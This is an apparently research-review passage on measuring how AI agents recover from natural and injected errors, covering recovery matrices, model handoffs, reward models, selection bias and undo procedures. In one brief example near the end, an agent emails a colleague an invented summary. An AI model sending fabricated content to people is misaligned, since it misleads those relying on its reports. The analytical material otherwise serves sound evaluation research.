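| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.5% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.1% | 27.6% | 24.7% |

GUI-Owl-32B lost 19 points before the error and another 13 because of it. A low score after a cross-agent takeover therefore doesn't necessarily mean an agent is bad at handling errors. The two weakest agents did slightly better with inherited work than from a clean start, presumably because other agents had already done part of the task correctly.

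How much an error lowered success also depended on when it occurred. Across 18 agents, errors in the first few steps lowered success by 8.8 points, while those after at least seven steps lowered it by 3.4. Inserting errors at random steps could therefore give a wrong estimate of their average effect, even if the errors were realistic.

Reasoning before acting had mixed effects on recovery here, although it nearly removed the blind spot in Tsui's text experiments. It raised the recovery rate of GPT-5.6 Terra from 27.5% to 45.0% on the human-verified cases but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-32B from 30.0% to 17.5%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B also did much worse from a clean start on the same tasks (11.3% versus 36.3%), so its problem wasn't specific to recovery.

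### The recovery matrix

Lim and colleagues had each of the six source agents take over just after the error in all 65 replayed cases. Each row of the table is the agent that took over, and each column is the agent that made the errors. The cells give the number of successful recoveries, with self-takeovers in bold.

| Recovering agent | Mobile-Agent (of 10) | Gemini (of 17) | GUI-Owl (of 10) | MAI-UI (of 9) | Qwen 2B (of 10) | Qwen 4B (of 9) |
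|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | **3** | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 1 | **9** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 2 | 7 | **1** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2 | 9 | 3 | **3** | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | **0** |

Lim and colleagues stress that an agent is rarely the best at recovering from its own errors. Only Mobile-Agent did better on its own errors than all five other agents did. They suggest that the states in which an agent first fails may not be the ones it is best equipped to repair.

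But this is about what we should expect if it makes no difference which agent made the errors. Each column has six agents, so if they were equally good, the one that made the errors would come first about one time in six. Mobile-Agent was also the best or joint best in every column, so its lead on its own errors probably reflects its general strength.

Turning each cell into a percentage and averaging gives a better test, although Lim and colleagues don't report this calculation. Suppose the recovery rate of agent i on errors made by agent j is

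rᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + c·[i = j],

where m is an overall average, aᵢ is the strength of the recovering agent, and bⱼ is how easy the source agent's errors are to repair. The term c is the advantage or penalty for facing one's own errors, so it counts only when i and j are the same. Each agent appears once as a row and once as a column among the six self-takeovers, and five times as each among the 30 cross-agent takeovers. The differences in strength and difficulty therefore cancel, leaving c as the gap between the two averages:

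- self-takeovers: (30.0 + 52.9 + 10.0 + 33.3 + 0.0 + 0.0) / 6 ≈ 21.0%
- cross-agent takeovers: 667.9 / 30 ≈ 22.3%.

Counting cases instead of averaging percentages gives a similar result. Agents recovered in 16 of 65 self-takeovers (24.6%) and 83 of 325 cross-agent takeovers (25.5%).

The averages differ by only about 1.2 points. If Qwen3-VL-4B had repaired one of its own nine errors, the self-takeover average would have risen by 1.9 points, reversing the gap. The matrix therefore shows no clear penalty or advantage for an agent's own errors, but with 9 to 17 cases per column, a real difference of several points could easily go undetected. The matrix also seems to use a single run per case. MAI-UI-8B recovered from 20 of the 65 errors in the matrix but from only 15 to 18 in the four repeat runs.

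Some features of the design could also hide a difference or create one:

- The cases in each column come from tasks on which that agent made a mistake. It may find those tasks unusually hard for other reasons, which would lower its self-recovery rate.
- Without the original reasoning in the history, the matrix tests whether agents cope better with situations they got themselves into, but says little about how they respond to their own words.
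- Some agents are closely related. Mobile-Agent-v3 adds planning and checking to the GUI-Owl models, and two of the other agents are Qwen3-VL models of different sizes. If related agents make similar mistakes, some cross-agent takeovers may be nearly on-policy.

### Which errors were easiest to repair

Recovery depended more on which agent made the error than on which agent tried to repair it. The six agents' overall recovery rates ranged from 12.3% to 41.5%, but together they recovered from 52.9% of Gemini's errors and only 1.7% of Qwen3-VL-2B's (one success in 60 attempts). All six would have looked much better at recovery in a study that took its errors only from Gemini than in one that took them only from Qwen3-VL-2B, even though all the errors are natural.

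This isn't purely an effect of the source agent. Each task contributed only one run, so Gemini's errors may have come from easier tasks. Some states may also have been beyond repair. Lim and colleagues had looked for successful recoveries by 27 agents and found none for 13 of the 65 replayed cases.

They attribute part of the difference to the type of error, which they divide into three classes:

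- **Execution:** the agent has the right plan but carries it out badly. One agent set a timer to 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35.
- **Direction:** the action works but takes the agent away from its goal. One agent moved a calendar on to November although the date it needed, 29 October, was already on the screen.
- **Stagnation:** the agent repeats something that has already failed, such as swiping through a list that doesn't move.

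Gemini, MAI-UI-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B had the highest shares of execution errors, and their errors were the easiest to repair. This makes sense because an agent can often fix an execution error by redoing the step, but after a direction error it first has to detect that its route is wrong. Bu and colleagues found a similar pattern on desktops.

The evidence from AndroidFlux is indirect, however, because Lim and colleagues don't report a recovery rate for each error type. The mix of types also can't explain all of the difference between sources. Execution errors made up 40.9% of Gemini's cases and 45.5% of MAI-UI-8B's, yet Gemini's cases were about twice as easy to repair.

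The mix also depends on how researchers find and label the errors. Stagnation accounted for 18.2% of Gemini's errors in the human-verified set but 76.4% in the model-verified set. The two sets contain different runs, but a gap this large suggests that the automated process finds different errors or classifies them differently.

### Handing over between strong and weak models

Work on coding agents also suggests that the effect of one agent taking over from another depends on which agent came first. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) switched models partway through SWE-bench problems. The new model received the edited files, either with the full record of the earlier work or with only a note that another agent had worked on the task. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points. In each row, the solo scores and the takeovers cover the same problems.

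| Model taking over | Previous model | Working alone | With the full record | With the edits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna (weaker) | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 (stronger) | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol (stronger) | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The stronger model performed worse when given a weaker model's record, while a stronger model's record helped the weaker one. *AgentBaton* (2026) also found that the best way to pass on a record depends on whether the stronger or the weaker model receives it. Strong models generally did at least as well with a weaker model's record in a log file as with the record placed directly in their context.

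This may help explain why full histories hurt in Letta's tests but helped in KC and Budathoki's. Letta's histories came from a much weaker model than the models that took over, while KC and Budathoki's came from the strongest of their three models.

Ganz and colleagues switched models at set points whether or not anything had gone wrong, so their results don't isolate recovery. The results do show that continuing from another model's history can raise or lower success, so having one agent take over from another doesn't always bias a measured recovery rate in the same direction.

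### A reward model trained on artificial errors

AndroidFlux also tests whether artificial errors can teach a model to judge recovery. A reward model scores possible actions, and developers use the scores to train agents. Lim and colleagues trained one on pairs of better and worse actions from an existing dataset. For an action a⁺ that should score higher than a⁻, training minimises

−log σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)),

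where r is the score and σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *UI-Genie*, starting with correct demonstrations of phone tasks. They made bad examples of whole runs by cutting demonstrations short, splicing in steps from other tasks, or adding unnecessary steps at the end. For single actions, they had an agent predict the next step of a demonstration and labelled the prediction wrong if it didn't match the demonstrated step. They also added wrong actions that an early version of their reward model had mistaken for right ones.

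The AndroidFlux pairs come from real outcomes. At each of 100 restored states, five agents each proposed a next action. The researchers carried out each proposal and had 12 agents continue from the result. They then paired the action that led to the most successes with the one that led to the fewest, if the difference was at least two successes.

The reward model correctly ranked 91.5% of 1,000 UI-Genie pairs but only 52% of the 100 AndroidFlux pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference data built by injecting errors into clean runs doesn't teach a model enough about recovery.

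The drop is large, but it isn't a clean comparison of artificial and natural errors, because an agent really proposed many of the wrong actions in UI-Genie. Those examples are still artificial in that the agent was always following a correct demonstration and never had to deal with the results of its own mistake. The reward model may therefore have failed because of covariate shift, whether or not the errors it learned from were realistic.

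The reward model's accuracy also dropped on pairs that didn't involve recovery. In 28 of the AndroidFlux pairs, no error had occurred beforehand, and the model ranked only 17 of those correctly (60.7%). Of the 72 pairs that followed an error, it ranked 35 correctly (48.6%).

The AndroidFlux labels may also be unreliable, because in half of the pairs the two actions differ by only two successes out of 12. If each of the 12 agents had a 50% chance of success after either action, two equally good actions would differ by two or more successes 54% of the time. The agents' success rates varied, which makes gaps this large by luck less common, but picking the best and worst of up to five actions makes them more common. Even a very good reward model might therefore score well below 100% on these pairs.

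Three specialist phone agents that had received no reward-model training did slightly better than the reward model. When Lim and colleagues ranked actions by the probability each agent gave them, the agents got 58 to 60 of the 100 pairs right. With so few pairs, this lead could be due to chance.

### Training on real error states

Finally, Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on different mixtures of situations, using 2,400 examples per mixture. In each situation, the model proposed eight actions, and training made it more likely to choose those the reward model scored highest. They didn't carry out any of the actions. They then tested the model on the 65 replayed tasks, both from a clean start and from just after the first error.

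| Training situations | Solved from a clean start | Recovered from the first error |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13 (20.0%) | 14 (21.5%) |
| UI-Genie only | 15 (23.1%) | 11 (16.9%) |
| Real first-error states only | 12 (18.5%) | 20 (30.8%) |
| 40% UI-Genie, 35% first-error states, 25% states just before the error | 18 (27.7%) | 17 (26.2%) |

Training on UI-Genie alone lowered recovery by three tasks, while training on real first-error states raised it by six. Each result comes from a single training run. In an earlier version of the experiment, two UI-Genie runs that differed only in their random seed were four tasks apart on the recovery test, so the three-task drop could easily be chance. The nine-task gap between the two kinds of training is more convincing.

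The same UI-Genie reward model scored the actions in every run, so the gap comes from the situations the model practised on, not from better feedback. Some of the gain could come from practice on similar tasks rather than from practice on errors, because the first-error states came from AndroidWorld, like the test, while the UI-Genie situations came from other collections of phone tasks. But if familiarity were the main reason, we would expect practice on first-error states to improve the model's clean-start score too, and it didn't.

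Hu and colleagues dealt with this problem better by using successful runs of the same tasks as their control. But neither study trained a model on artificial errors in the same apps and at the same steps as the real ones.

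## Recoveries counted in ordinary runs

Researchers can also study recovery without injecting errors or restoring old states, by reading complete runs, marking each error the agent made, and counting how many it repaired before the run ended. Every error is then natural and on-policy, and the agent faces it with its own history intact. The resulting recovery rate is an average over the errors an agent actually makes, and researchers who inject errors are trying to estimate that same rate. But people have to decide what counts as an error and as a repair, and the agent faces each error only once.

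### From the decisive error to lock-in

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code and run commands in a terminal. They gathered 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model worked in three scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to the machine and return the results. The researchers kept 89 tasks so they could compare all 21 combinations of model and scaffold on the same work. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed, with more than 63,000 steps in total.

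In each failed run, annotators marked three steps:

- the decisive error, which determined the failure but wasn't necessarily the run's first error
- lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign of the error, if there was one.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. The two agreed closely on the timing of the three steps (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), though working from the model's draft may have increased their agreement.

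Lock-in means that the agent didn't repair its error, though repair may still have been possible. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent began building a website in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6. The first visible sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository. The agent could presumably still have moved the finished pages to the right place, and a different agent taking over at step 10 might have noticed the problem.

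Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and a visible sign by about step 16. The median window for repair was one step, shorter than these figures suggest. 39.1% of decisive errors locked in immediately, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. This isn't a recovery rate, because a run can succeed only if the agent overcomes every error that would have made it fail. About 433 successful runs and all 1,184 failed runs contained an error, so I estimate that roughly 27% of runs with an error still succeeded. This estimate counts runs rather than errors, and it leaves out errors that agents repaired in runs that later failed.

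Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a sign appears than on whether the agent acts on it. The comparison is uneven because recovery never becomes impossible in a successful run, so a response at any point counts, whereas in failed runs the first sign often came after recovery was already impossible. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem.

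### Repairs by desktop and web agents

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted individual errors. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 986 runs on OSWorld by desktop agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and 273 runs by a web agent built on GPT-5. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. Where the models' labels differed, the researchers reread the whole run and decided on the labels together.

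For each error, they recorded when it began, when the agent visibly noticed it and when the agent repaired it. They also defined what the record had to show for an error to count as repaired. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed the mistake at step 5 and reopened the airline's website at step 8.

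The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 51.7%. In 172 of these repairs, they showed no sign of noticing the error. An agent might, for example, keep switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product. Repairs were usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78 steps.

The repair rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The web records contained no screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence that a repair had worked, which could explain some of the gap.

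Agents also recover from errors without help in everyday use. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sends corrective advice to coding agents. When the advice arrived late, some agents had already recovered.

### Later errors in the same run

Duan and colleagues also examined whether repairing one error helps an agent with the next. They found 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had repaired the first before the second began. It repaired the second in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, but in only 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed. They attribute the difference to the agent's ability to reuse what worked the first time.

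The gap could also arise without any learning. Every same-type pair begins with an error that the agent repaired, so these pairs over-represent the types of error it finds easy to repair on that task. Duan and colleagues' counting method may add to this bias. They count an error that returns after a repair as a new error, and they pair each repaired error with every later one. A run in which an agent makes and fixes the same slip six times therefore contributes 15 pairs, all of them successes. To isolate learning, researchers would need to compare later errors with equally difficult errors that agents met for the first time.

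### Selection on failure

In ReInBench, desktop agents repaired more than half of their errors. In CUA-Recovery, no agent's recovery rate on its own errors exceeded 25.5%, even with three attempts. The two studies used different agents and tasks, and also selected errors differently. Recovery-Bench and the desktop benchmarks take their cases from failed runs. For the harder level of ParaRecover, Guan and colleagues likewise choose errors that the agent did not resolve immediately in real runs. These tests exclude errors that an agent repairs straight away, a bias called selection on failure.

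For example, if an agent immediately repairs 60 of 100 errors and a replay succeeds on 10 of the other 40, the benchmark's recovery rate is 25% instead of 60%.

The size of the gap depends on how much errors differ in difficulty. Let r be the chance that the agent repairs a given error, with mean μ and variance σ² across all its errors. An error enters the benchmark only if the agent fails to repair it, which has probability 1 − r. If a replay is an independent second attempt with the same chance of success, then

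benchmark rate = E[r(1 − r)] / E[1 − r] = μ − σ² / (1 − μ).

If all errors were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the agent would repair about 24 of the 40, so the benchmark result would also be 60%. A result of 25% corresponds to a variance of 0.14, since 0.60 − 0.14/0.40 = 0.25. This would happen if some errors were very easy for the agent to repair and others very hard.

Data from Duan and colleagues suggest that collecting errors only from failed runs would considerably lower the measured recovery rate, even if researchers included the errors that agents had repaired in those runs. Among runs with errors, agents repaired an average of 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones.

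Benchmark scores can be low even without selection on failure. Dokme and colleagues avoid such selection by searching both successful and failed runs and choosing errors without regard to whether any model later recovered. Their 12 models still completed only 22 of 1,437 recoveries without help. But these errors are unwanted changes to stored data, which the software often accepts without returning an error. An agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line, for example, receives a success message. Some of the errors are also impossible to correct.

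### Errors that annotators miss

Counting errors in ordinary runs, by contrast, makes the recovery rate look too high when neither the agent nor the annotators notice an error, because that error goes unrepaired and uncounted. Suppose the agent in the example also made 50 errors that went unnoticed. Its true recovery rate would be 60 out of 150, or 40%, but the annotators would still report 60%.

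ReInBench's results suggest that its annotators missed some errors. Agents completed the task in only 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every marked error. Some of the remaining runs may have failed for reasons such as running out of steps, but others probably contained an unmarked error that the agent didn't repair.

Silent errors are probably hardest to find in successful runs, because annotators have no failure to explain. In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, almost half of the successful runs ended with an error still in place. To find such errors, Dokme and colleagues use a program that compares each change in the data with a reference solution. It flagged possible errors in 1,185 of 4,568 runs. The program can miss errors that don't change the data, such as giving a user wrong information, and it can flag a valid alternative solution as an error.

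Annotators can also miss errors, which is more likely to raise the measured recovery rate than lower it, because an error that nobody notices probably goes unrepaired more often than one that somebody notices. Missing errors that an agent repairs without comment would lower the rate.

### What counts as one error

The recovery rate also depends on how researchers count repeated failures. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra controlling robots. The model stated the purpose of each action, and a second copy of it judged whether the action had succeeded. The model recovered from 57.7% of 12,163 failed actions by the end of the run. The rate was 76.2% when only the first failure in each run was counted.

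They present this as evidence that their estimate is robust, but a difference of 18.5 points is large. If a robot tries five times to pick up an object and fails each time, the first method counts five unrepaired failures and the second counts one. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts before a repair as part of the same error. The two studies could therefore report different rates for the same behaviour.

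### Agents that make different errors

Even with identical counting rules, these rates are as hard to compare between agents as self-takeover results, because each agent faces its own errors. In the robot study, GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate ranged from 17% to 100% across 12 sets of tasks. It recovered from 68.2% of incomplete movements but only 29.6% of failures in which it controlled a tool properly without achieving the intended effect.

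An agent can repair a larger share of every kind of error than another agent and still have a lower overall recovery rate. Suppose agent A makes 80 wrong clicks and repairs 60, and misreads the task 20 times and repairs 5. Its overall rate is 65%. Agent B makes only 10 wrong clicks and repairs 8, and misreads the task 20 times and repairs 6. B repairs a larger share of both kinds of error, but its overall rate is 47% because it makes far fewer wrong clicks, which are easier to repair.

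The desktop results in ReInBench show a related problem. The figures per run in this table follow from the published counts.

| Model | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and left slightly fewer unrepaired. The gap in repair rates depends on which tasks are counted. On tasks where all three agents made errors, Kimi's rate fell to 52.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was almost unchanged at 64.4%.

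Agents can make different errors even on the same tasks, so differences in their recovery rates may partly reflect which errors they made. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt the same 150 tasks based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V, then looked for the first error in each run. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 65.7% of its first errors within ten decisions and GPT-6.1 Sol from 49.3%, while the other four models recovered from 21.6% to 25.6%. Across all six, the models recovered from 19.6% of perception errors, such as misreading the map, and 36.3% of calibration errors, such as steering too hard. Astra had the highest rate in three of the four error categories, so the mix of categories probably doesn't explain its whole lead. But its errors may have been easier or harder than the other models' errors in the same category.

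## Natural and artificial faults in the same study

Comparing recovery rates across studies can't show how the source of the errors affects recovery, because the tasks, agents and scoring usually differ too. A study that uses both natural and artificial errors can hold these constant. Software engineers have made such comparisons since the 1990s because they also need errors to test on.

### Mutation testing

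Programmers check a program with a test suite, a collection of short tests that run parts of the program and compare the results with the correct ones. A good suite catches most of a program's bugs, but nobody knows in advance what all the bugs are, so in mutation testing researchers use artificial ones. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a replaced number. These copies are called mutants, and a suite's mutation score is the share of them that make at least one test fail.

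Some mutants are impossible to catch. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching notes on software testing, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers by returning a if a < b and b otherwise. If the tool changes "<" to ">", the function returns the larger number, and a test with 1 and 2 catches the bug. If the tool changes "<" to "≤", the function still gives the right answer for every input. Mutants like this lower the score of even a perfect test suite, much as unrepairable errors lower an agent's recovery rate.

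Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with bugs that developers had made. They started with 1,179 changes marked as bug fixes in five open-source Java programs. They kept the 357 bugs that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes, then made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected programs.

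When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test so that it catches the bug. Just and colleagues compared each test suite with and without this test. If the test also caught mutants that the rest of the suite had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants. By this measure, 73% of the real bugs were coupled to at least one mutant.

That figure partly reflects how much of the program the new tests ran. A test that runs previously untested code will probably catch some mutants there, whatever the real bug was. New tests caught extra mutants in 94% of the cases where they ran previously untested code, and in 59% of the cases where they ran no such code.

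The other 95 bugs were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, such as passing two arguments in the wrong order. They saw no obvious way to imitate the remaining 63. In 37 of these, the developer had used the wrong algorithm, and the fix was to rewrite or modify it. Others depended on unusual circumstances. For example, one program multiplied two whole numbers to check whether either was zero, which fails when the product is too large to store and overflows to zero.

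Mutants were still useful for comparing test suites. For 194 of the real bugs, Just and colleagues had automatically generated suites that caught the bug and others that missed it. For 182 of these bugs, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison covered only code that both suites ran. But mutation scores were a poor guide to whether a suite would catch bugs that were not coupled to mutants. The sample also contains only bugs that developers had found and fixed, so it can't show how well mutants represent bugs that nobody noticed.

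Earlier results had been mixed. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real bugs, but that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Just and colleagues point out that only one of the eight programs in that study contained real bugs. When other researchers repeated the study on that program with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real bugs. Whether artificial bugs are a good substitute for real ones therefore seems to depend on how researchers make them.

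This precedent is more relevant to whether an error is natural than to whether it is on-policy. A test suite is not the source of the bugs it is meant to catch, but an agent may have to notice a mistake that its own policy produced.

### ParaRecover

ParaRecover, which Guan and colleagues published in September 2026, contains both natural and injected errors. Its 10,626 cases involve agents that plan several tool calls at once. In each case, the agent receives its previous plan and the latest results. It then has to work out what went wrong and write a new plan. Another language model simulates the tools.

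Guan and colleagues selected some cases by hand from real runs and made others by injecting one or more of 14 error types into correct runs. They divided the cases into two levels:

- **Level 1:** the error occurred in the round just before the agent takes over.
- **Level 2:** an error has spread across several rounds, or the run contains several errors. For the artificial cases, the researchers injected random errors into later steps of runs that were already flawed.

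The scores, from 0 to 100, cover the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis of the error and the strategy for fixing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, with 69.2 on Level 1 and 66.9 on Level 2. GPT-4o mini scored 42.0 and 36.9. The models nevertheless completed between 88.8% and 94.8% of the tasks, often inefficiently. In one case, an agent blamed the wrong step for an empty result and needed 18 rounds for a task that should have taken six.

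Errors that produced no error message tended to be harder to diagnose. Guan and colleagues examined two models in detail, and both scored lowest at diagnosing redundant tool calls, which usually don't cause a failure. At Level 1, GPT-4o mini scored 31.9 on redundant calls and 57.4 on wrong parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69.3 and 84.3.

These results can't show whether natural errors are harder than injected ones, because Guan and colleagues report scores by model, level and error type, but not by source. All 14 error types occur in real runs, which makes the injected errors more plausible, but an injected wrong parameter could still be much more obvious than one an agent chooses on its own. Guan and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could make the comparison if the cases are labelled by source.

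### Broken undo procedures

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports results for natural and injected errors separately. The researchers studied agents that modify their own scaffold, for example by changing a setting or adding a tool. Each modification needs a procedure that can undo it. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the procedure must record the old value and then restore it. A procedure that always restores 30 would fail if the limit had been 45, so the researchers tested each procedure from many starting states.

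The errors here are faults in the undo procedure. In most conditions, the model received feedback from a checking program after each failed attempt, so the experiment measures how well the model repairs errors but not whether it recognizes them.

For the artificial errors, Sah and colleagues damaged 120 undo procedures, for example by deleting the step that records the old value. For the natural errors, they had a model attempt 600 tasks once each. In 197 cases, the modification worked but the undo procedure failed. The model gpt-oss-120b then had up to four attempts to repair each procedure.

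| Help given to the model | Injected errors repaired (of 120) | Natural errors repaired (of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only new attempts | 4 (3.3%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| General feedback | 104 (86.7%) | 0 |
| Raw output of the checks | 101 (84.2%) | 0 |
| Type of defect | 114 (95.0%) | 0 |
| Specific hints | 117 (97.5%) | 0 |

A researcher who tested only the injected errors would have concluded that feedback nearly solves the problem. But the two sets of errors differed in more than origin. Sah and colleagues found that 180 of the 197 natural errors didn't fit any of the defect types they had injected. Hu and colleagues found a similar mismatch on desktops. The model also couldn't have repaired many of the natural errors with the operations it could use.

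The model had to write its procedures in a small language that could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules (which choose the model for each request). The language could not restore files, network connections or the order of the components that process each request. To find out which errors were repairable, Sah and colleagues wrote a program that records the state before each change and then undoes the changes in reverse order. The program produced a working procedure in 48 of the 197 cases. After they added the missing operations to the language, it succeeded in 191.

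They then tested the model with both versions of the language and two kinds of feedback. Brief feedback identified the affected parts of the scaffold and the general defect. Detailed feedback also listed exactly what the procedure had failed to restore.

| Language and feedback | Repairable in the original language (48) | Repairable only in the extended language (143) | All natural errors (197) |
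|---|---|---|---|
| Original, brief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, detailed | 38 | 0 | 38 (19.3%) |
| Extended, brief | 38 | 142 | 180 (91.4%) |
| Extended, detailed | 34 | 133 | 167 (84.8%) |

With the extended language and brief feedback, the model repaired 91.4% of the natural errors, close to its results on the injected ones. The missing operations therefore explain most of the original gap, but not all of it, because the model had also failed on the 48 errors that were repairable in the original language. With detailed feedback and no new operations, it repaired 38 of those. With the extended language, it also repaired 38 of the 48, although these errors didn't require the new operations. The experiment doesn't show why the extension helped.

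Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, did less well with the extended language and brief feedback, repairing only 18 of 48 errors from the group that needed the new operations. Sah and colleagues also changed how the model generated its answers, so the drop may not come entirely from the switch in models. They report no results for Qwen on the injected errors, so we can't compare its repair rates on the two kinds.

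### Solvability by construction

Sah and colleagues made each of the 120 injected errors by damaging an undo procedure that worked, so they knew that each error had at least one repair. Many other artificial errors also have a known repair. For example, if a script changes the number of trophies in an agent's cart from 10 to 40, the agent can change it back.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can reverse the damage with the actions available to it. If the script also places the order and the shop doesn't allow cancellations, the researcher knows what the correct order was but the agent can't restore it. Even when a repair is possible, it may be hard to find. In the first experiment, new attempts without feedback fixed only 3.3% of the injected errors.

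Natural errors aren't guaranteed to have a repair, so researchers have to look for one themselves, as Dokme and colleagues did before testing their models. Failing to find a repair doesn't prove that an error is unsolvable. Sah and colleagues' program failed on six natural errors even with the extended language, which they attribute to limitations of the program, such as confusing a tool's name with its identifier.

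A fair comparison should therefore use only natural errors with a known repair, or report those without one separately. In EvoUndo, with detailed feedback and the original language, the success rate is 19.3% on all natural errors and 79.2% on those known to be repairable. However, excluding the other errors makes the sample less representative of ordinary use, where agents also make mistakes they can't undo.

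### The recoverable fraction

The recoverable fraction is the share of failures from which success is still possible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, developed a way to test this, which they published in October 2026. Their main experiments used τ-bench, in which agents serve customers of an airline or a shop, and a program checks the final state of the database. The test works as follows:

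1. Apply the reference solution to a fresh database and record the result.
2. Cut a failed run short at each step and restore the database as it was at that point.
3. Apply the remaining actions of the reference solution, and check whether the database reaches the recorded result.

The point of no return is the step after which the reference solution no longer works. Naagarajan and Streif found one in only 66 of 596 failed runs by agents built on Llama-3.1-8B. In the other 530, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible. The share of failed runs with a point of no return was 36.4% on the airline tasks and 2.3% on the shop tasks. In one comparison of agents on the airline tasks, it ranged from 0% to 35.3%.

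An injected error has a known location, but a natural failure may have no single step that caused it. This matters for benchmarks that resume natural failures from a root-cause step. When Naagarajan and Streif found no point of no return, they labelled the step at which the agent gave up, which was usually near the end. Always choosing the last step therefore matched 67% to 96% of the labels on three sets of runs. On failures with a verified point of no return, rules based only on position did about as well as guessing.

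They also applied the test to two other benchmarks, where the percentages ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom support tasks. They describe these figures as a measure of recoverability but define them as the share of failures in which some step made success impossible, so a higher figure means that fewer failures were recoverable. The 7.6% doesn't seem to fit this definition, because the test found a decisive step in 120 of the 198 coding runs (61%). It may instead be the share that remained recoverable, so it isn't safe to compare the two figures.

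The result also depends heavily on what counts as a repair. For the coding agent, Naagarajan and Streif applied the reference fix after each step and required the repaired program to pass its tests. When they checked only whether the fix could still be applied to the edited files, they classified 52.4% of the runs as unrecoverable. But an agent that can restore the original files could then apply the fix.

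The database test has a similar limitation because it doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions. Suppose an agent has put nine trophies in the cart and the reference solution is to add ten and place the order. Applying that solution would produce an order for 19, so the test would classify the error as unrecoverable, even though a real agent could change the quantity to ten.

Allowing more kinds of repair can only raise the recoverable fraction. In EvoUndo, the extended language raised the share of errors with a known repair from 24% to 97%. A stricter definition of success can only lower the recoverable fraction. For example, after GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague its invented summary, it could still have sent a correction. That would count as a repair if the goal was for the colleague to have the right information in the end, but not if the agent was supposed to send only one email and it had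 to be accurate.

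## How the source of errors biases a recovery rate

Injecting errors can bias a study's estimate of an agent's recovery rate if the mix of error types is wrong, or if the injected errors are easier or harder to recover from than the agent's own errors of the same type. Researchers can often correct for the wrong mix after the experiment, but correcting for the wrong difficulty usually requires a new experiment.

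### Frequency and recovery within each type

Suppose researchers sort an agent's errors into types, such as wrong clicks and misread numbers. Let pₖ be the share of type k among the errors the agent makes in use, and rₖ the share of those errors from which it recovers. Its recovery rate in use is then

R = Σₖ pₖ rₖ.

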